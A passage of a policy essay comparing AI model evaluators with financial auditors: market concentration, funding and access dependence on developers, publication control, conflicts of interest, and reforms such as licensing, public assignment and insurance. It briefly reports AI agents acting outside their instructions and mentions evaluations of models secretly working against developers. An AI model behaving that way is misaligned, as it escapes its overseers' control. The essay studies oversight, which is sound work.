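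Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to go further. Its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), as summarised by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, described a fragile market with high barriers to entry. The CMA wanted two firms to audit each FTSE 350 company jointly, and Clifford Chance's *CMA proposals to reform the statutory audit market* (2019) notes that one had to come from outside the Big Four. This would have given smaller firms the experience they lacked. The CMA also wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses separately.

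The separation went ahead by agreement with the firms, but joint audits did not. The government later favoured a milder scheme in which a smaller firm would audit part of a large company's group. It also planned to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, but abandoned that plan in January 2026. The FRC still has no specific powers over competition, so it relies mostly on encouragement. Smaller firms that invest in their quality controls may get lighter inspection in 2026 and 2027 to give them room to grow, although audits are weakest in that part of the market.

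American proposals have also had drawbacks. Breaking up the largest firms could leave them without the scale and expertise that large audits need, and capping their liability could make them less careful. GAO found no proposal with wide support and recommended none.

### How many organisations can assess frontier AI?

No official register of AI evaluators exists, so any count is rough. Frontier developers name perhaps a dozen outside organisations in their safety reports as having tested their models, and the British and US governments also have testing bodies. Many of these organisations specialise. For example, SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, and Irregular tests whether they can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may therefore have only two or three evaluators to choose from for any one kind of risk, much like the oil company GAO described.

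Expertise is one barrier to entry. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team. Evaluators also need strong security, because anyone who holds details or a copy of an unreleased model is a target for thieves. A start-up has to pay for this security before it has earned much.

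Access may be the main reason a few firms could come to dominate AI auditing. A company that needs a financial audit has to open its books to whichever firm it hires, or the firm can refuse to give a clean opinion. Where no law requires an outside evaluation, an AI developer can turn an evaluator away. The evaluators that developers let in learn how frontier models work, which makes them the natural choice next time. Developers therefore influence which evaluators become experts, a power that audit clients have never had to the same degree.

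Reputation and liability favor established firms in AI evaluation much as they do in accounting. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the AI policy group Fathom, looks at the broader business of testing AI products for the companies that use them. It reports that a large company needing an evaluator calls one of a "handful of recognized names" because no accreditation shows who else is competent. Uncertainty over who pays if a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm also discourages newcomers.

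Accounting firms merged because they needed offices in a hundred countries. AI evaluators mostly don't face that pressure, since a small team can test a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Few buyers as well

There are also very few frontier developers. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, whereas Andersen got about 0.5% of its income from Enron. The same rough arithmetic that put Andersen's threshold at one in 180 puts the evaluator's at one in five, so the evaluator would gain by giving in to a client unless the chance of a ruinous scandal was higher than that. Concern for its reputation is therefore a much weaker safeguard. Evaluators funded by grants avoid this financial pressure, but they still need developers to give them access.

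The Big Four look attractive on this measure, because even a large fee from an AI developer would be a tiny part of their revenue. They are also moving into AI auditing. PwC, for example, launched a service called Assurance for AI in 2025. But the firms have commercial alliances with developers. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and its largest customer. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make its Claude models available to more than 470,000 staff, and the two companies planned to develop products together for regulated industries.

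SEC rules forbid most direct business relationships between auditors and their clients beyond ordinary purchases, so an accounting firm with a comparable alliance would probably have to end it before auditing that partner's accounts. AI evaluation has no equivalent rule. The fee for an evaluation might be trivial to PwC or Deloitte, but access to a developer's products could be worth a great deal to their consulting businesses. Andersen was in a similar position because Enron also paid it for consulting.

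### Would licensing create competition?

Fathom's essay takes a more hopeful view, arguing that shared standards, accreditation and clear liability would let buyers recognise good evaluators and let new evaluators prove themselves. It calls financial auditing perhaps the closest analogy. It also cites product safety, where organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, are part of a testing and certification industry worth more than $400 billion.

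This is plausible for the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, insurance or medicine. They would be varied customers, like the small public companies whose audit market is already competitive. It is less plausible for frontier models. Financial auditing has had standards, licences and guaranteed demand for decades, and hundreds of firms audit US public companies, yet four of them audit nearly all the largest. Licensing would not add many buyers either. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law, would require a licensed evaluator only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

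Licensing could help most by giving every qualified evaluator a legal right of access, so developers could no longer decide who gains experience. It would also impose costs that burden small organisations most, as inspections do in accounting. If only two or three evaluators could meet the standard, the regulator would face the problem prosecutors faced with KPMG. Revoking one licence might leave developers with a single organisation able to provide the evaluation they need by law.

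## How independent are AI evaluators, and who else could choose and pay them?

An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them heavily. An accounting firm depends on its clients mainly for fees, but an AI evaluator also needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records and to publish what it finds. Its staff must understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked at a developer or could easily get a job at one.

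### Money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their models, is the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' fees. Its money comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns away donations from frontier developers' staff. Even so, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

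METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation that takes them is not independent. This is partly right, because METR uses some of them for research and engineering that it would otherwise have to pay for, which is a subsidy. But tokens spent on testing a developer's own model are like the books that a company opens to its auditor, which nobody regards as payment.

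Gyges also traces the source of METR's donations. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. This seems a weaker source of influence than the tokens, because a donor two steps away can't easily reward one favourable report. Still, an outsider might reasonably trust METR less on learning of the connection.

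Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, sells its services. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says Apollo generally asks for the market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they leave the client-pays model in place. A developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can't withhold the fee, but it can give the next contract to someone else.

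The consulting company Accenture has larger commercial ties. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and said that Anthropic would fund the work directly. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet.

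Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. But the Accenture staff who run the Anthropic account may depend on it far more than their company does, as David Duncan depended on the Enron account.

### Being invited back

Developers can usually turn evaluators away, which gives evaluators a reason to keep them happy. An evaluator that loses access to a leading developer loses the systems it studies, and probably some of its appeal to donors and recruits. The prospect of another invitation can therefore influence an evaluator much as the prospect of another fee influences an accounting firm, even if the developer never makes a threat.

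This kind of pressure is difficult to regulate. A rule can forbid payments that depend on the findings, but a developer can always give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back, such as security or a change of research priorities. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

A developer can also reduce access during an evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. For example, Transluce's *Announcing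 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

Apollo Research had a broader agreement, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying models during training, testing and internal use. By early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

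The dispute is evidence both for and against evaluators' independence. If Apollo is right, a developer can shrink an evaluation after announcing it. But Apollo complained publicly about the company less than three weeks into the programme, though it presumably still wants the company's invitations. It could do so safely because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to publish a weak report without explaining why it was weak.

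### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

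*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secrets, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

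Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In a Ukrainian article on the announcement, Sizov (2026) reported that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

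These terms are good on paper, and much better than the control Reuters described. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish, so the strongest protection covers the one evaluator that takes no fee. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such cuts matter more in AI evaluation than in accounting. An accountant's opinion can be short because readers know which standards it applies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. So readers need to see the evidence to judge the conclusion. Some of the best evidence may be about how the developer trained the model, which is what the developer most wants to keep secret.

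### Job offers and investors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to be free of the developer's organisational and financial control and to fill in a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds many gaps in the standard.

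One problem is that the checklist asks whether staff work for the developer, or a direct competitor, while they evaluate it, so someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. According to Bak-Coleman, one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". Scientific journals use a wider test. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

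Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for this case, so METR seems to have told its readers more than the checklist required. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. The American accounting profession's code requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to report it and leave the audit. An evaluator with dozens of staff could usually apply the same rule to its employees.

The second gap concerns competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the work. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the investment did influence Goodfire, it would probably make the company too hard on OpenAI, whereas most critics of auditors worry about leniency. But OpenAI could dismiss a damaging finding as a rival's work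 even if the finding was correct.

Many of the ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. Gyges notes that METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

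That reply explains why the ties exist, and it has some merit. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says the group must hire people who might otherwise work for developers, because the safety arguments it checks depend on fine details of training. With a long ban on former employees, it would lose much of that expertise. But a good reason for a tie doesn't make the tie harmless, and accounting firms also had good reasons to hire people who knew their clients. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, which is close to the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the test and doubts that the field passes it, since investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among all three.

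This shows that a reader would find it hard to tell if METR, Apollo or Goodfire had softened a finding, but not that any of them has.

### What the rules require

Most of the current rules are voluntary. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a frontier developer may not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. Evaluators should also have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture the same day. Accenture would probably fail the condition about other business because it is Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer.

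In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, developers also pledged, by Anthropic's account, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description does not define "independent". Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible, even though the programme falls short of what Altman had promised. A developer can apparently keep the accord's pledge without giving evaluators anything like an employee's access.

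Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law signed in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The IVO would also report to federal overseers. Both measures forbid auditors to hold a financial interest in the developer or take a fee that depends on the result, but they let the developer retain and pay its auditor.

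States are trying weaker versions of the same idea. Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A California bill that would have offered stronger legal protection failed in 2026.

The bans on financial interests and result-based fees address the most obvious conflicts. Andersen would have satisfied both, since its fees from Enron did not formally depend on approving the accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley went further, and an equivalent of its ban on non-audit services would stop a consulting company from evaluating a developer whose products it helps other businesses install. Rotating the person in charge would be easy for a large consulting company but difficult for a small nonprofit with only one or two experts on a subject. A cooling-off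 period modelled on the accounting rule would not cover most AI researchers, because that rule applies only to chief executives and senior finance officers.

Federal licensing of AI evaluators could provide some of the inspection that the PCAOB provides in accounting, but the regulator would have to examine evaluators' work and not just their paperwork. Even if AI rules copied Sarbanes-Oxley in full, AI companies would still pay their own evaluators.

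### Assignment by a public body

The most direct alternative is for a public body to choose the evaluator. Each frontier developer would pay a levy, perhaps based on its revenue or its spending on computing, into a common fund. The public body would list qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer for a fixed term and pay it from the fund. The developer would have to give the evaluator access and could not dismiss it.

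Assigning evaluators and paying them from pooled fees would change their incentives considerably. An evaluator with only a few paying clients risks a large part of its income when it refuses one of them. Under the new arrangement it would lose no income by refusing, so even a small chance of scandal would be a reason to refuse. The Gujarat experiment is also encouraging, although it included surprise re-checks, which a public body would probably need to copy.

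The main difficulty is that the public body might do the job badly. It would need enough expertise to match evaluators with risks. The evaluators would also depend on it, and through it on politicians. The PCAOB's levy freed it from the companies it oversees, but did not stop the SEC from cutting its budget in 2026. Political support may also be weak, since the White House prefers the industry to police itself, according to Curi.

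A law could reduce this risk by setting the levy several years ahead and letting evaluators publish without the public body's approval. One public body is also easier to watch than a dozen private contracts. Random assignment would help even though there are few evaluators. With only two or three candidates, it would not add much variety, but it would stop the developer from choosing the one it prefers.

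### Licences that can be revoked

Under the licensing proposals, developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, but an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved later failed. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to verify that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea under the name of regulatory markets, and Fathom promotes a version in which companies would choose whether to seek certification.

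Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does and that competition will keep improving their methods. AI Frontiers objects that an IVO whose clients choose and pay it has a financial reason to set a low standard. Competition could make this worse, because developers can choose whichever IVO is easiest to satisfy. The threat of losing its licence might not stop an IVO from setting a low standard, because serious failures may come years after the approval, when the people responsible have left, and a regulator with only three IVOs would hesitate to close one.

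The best answer is for a regulator to check IVOs' work before a disaster happens. Sizov noted that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two in autumn 2026. A regulator could compare such incidents with what each IVO had said about the model beforehand, and have a second team repeat a sample of the IVO's tests. It could then fine an IVO or bar it from taking new clients long before revoking its licence. This might work well for common failures, but it would reveal much less about the rare catastrophes that worry many researchers most, because an IVO could be careless about those for years without anyone noticing.

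### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer has to pay if the developer causes harm, so it risks its own money when it judges how safe the developer is. It could inspect the developer itself or hire an evaluator, then charge more for careless practices or refuse cover. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be undercharging for a risk it bears itself. An auditor, by contrast, collects the same fee whether or not its opinion is right, so a wrong opinion costs it money only if someone sues it or its reputation suffers.

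Whether insurers could price these risks is much less certain. They normally estimate losses from past claims, and frontier AI has very few. The largest losses could also exceed any insurer's capital. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. A precaution that cost $50 million and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

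Insurers might also find it cheaper to help their customers avoid liability than to make them safer. An employee of an AI insurance start-up raises this possibility in a LawAI article and asks whether third-party verification will turn into box-ticking.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) partly answers this by making AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. The companies might then insure one another, as many large American law firms do, through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). US nuclear operators already share part of the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Five developers that each put up $10 billion would cover $50 billion, only a twentieth of the loss in the example. But the developers would know far more about the risks than an ordinary insurer, and each would have a reason to stop the others from being reckless.

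The mutual's members would also have to rely on someone else to inspect their rivals' models, because developers that worry that an evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor are unlikely to let in the competitor's own staff. The mutual would probably have to employ its own evaluators, paid from the common fund, and ensure that no single developer could dismiss them.
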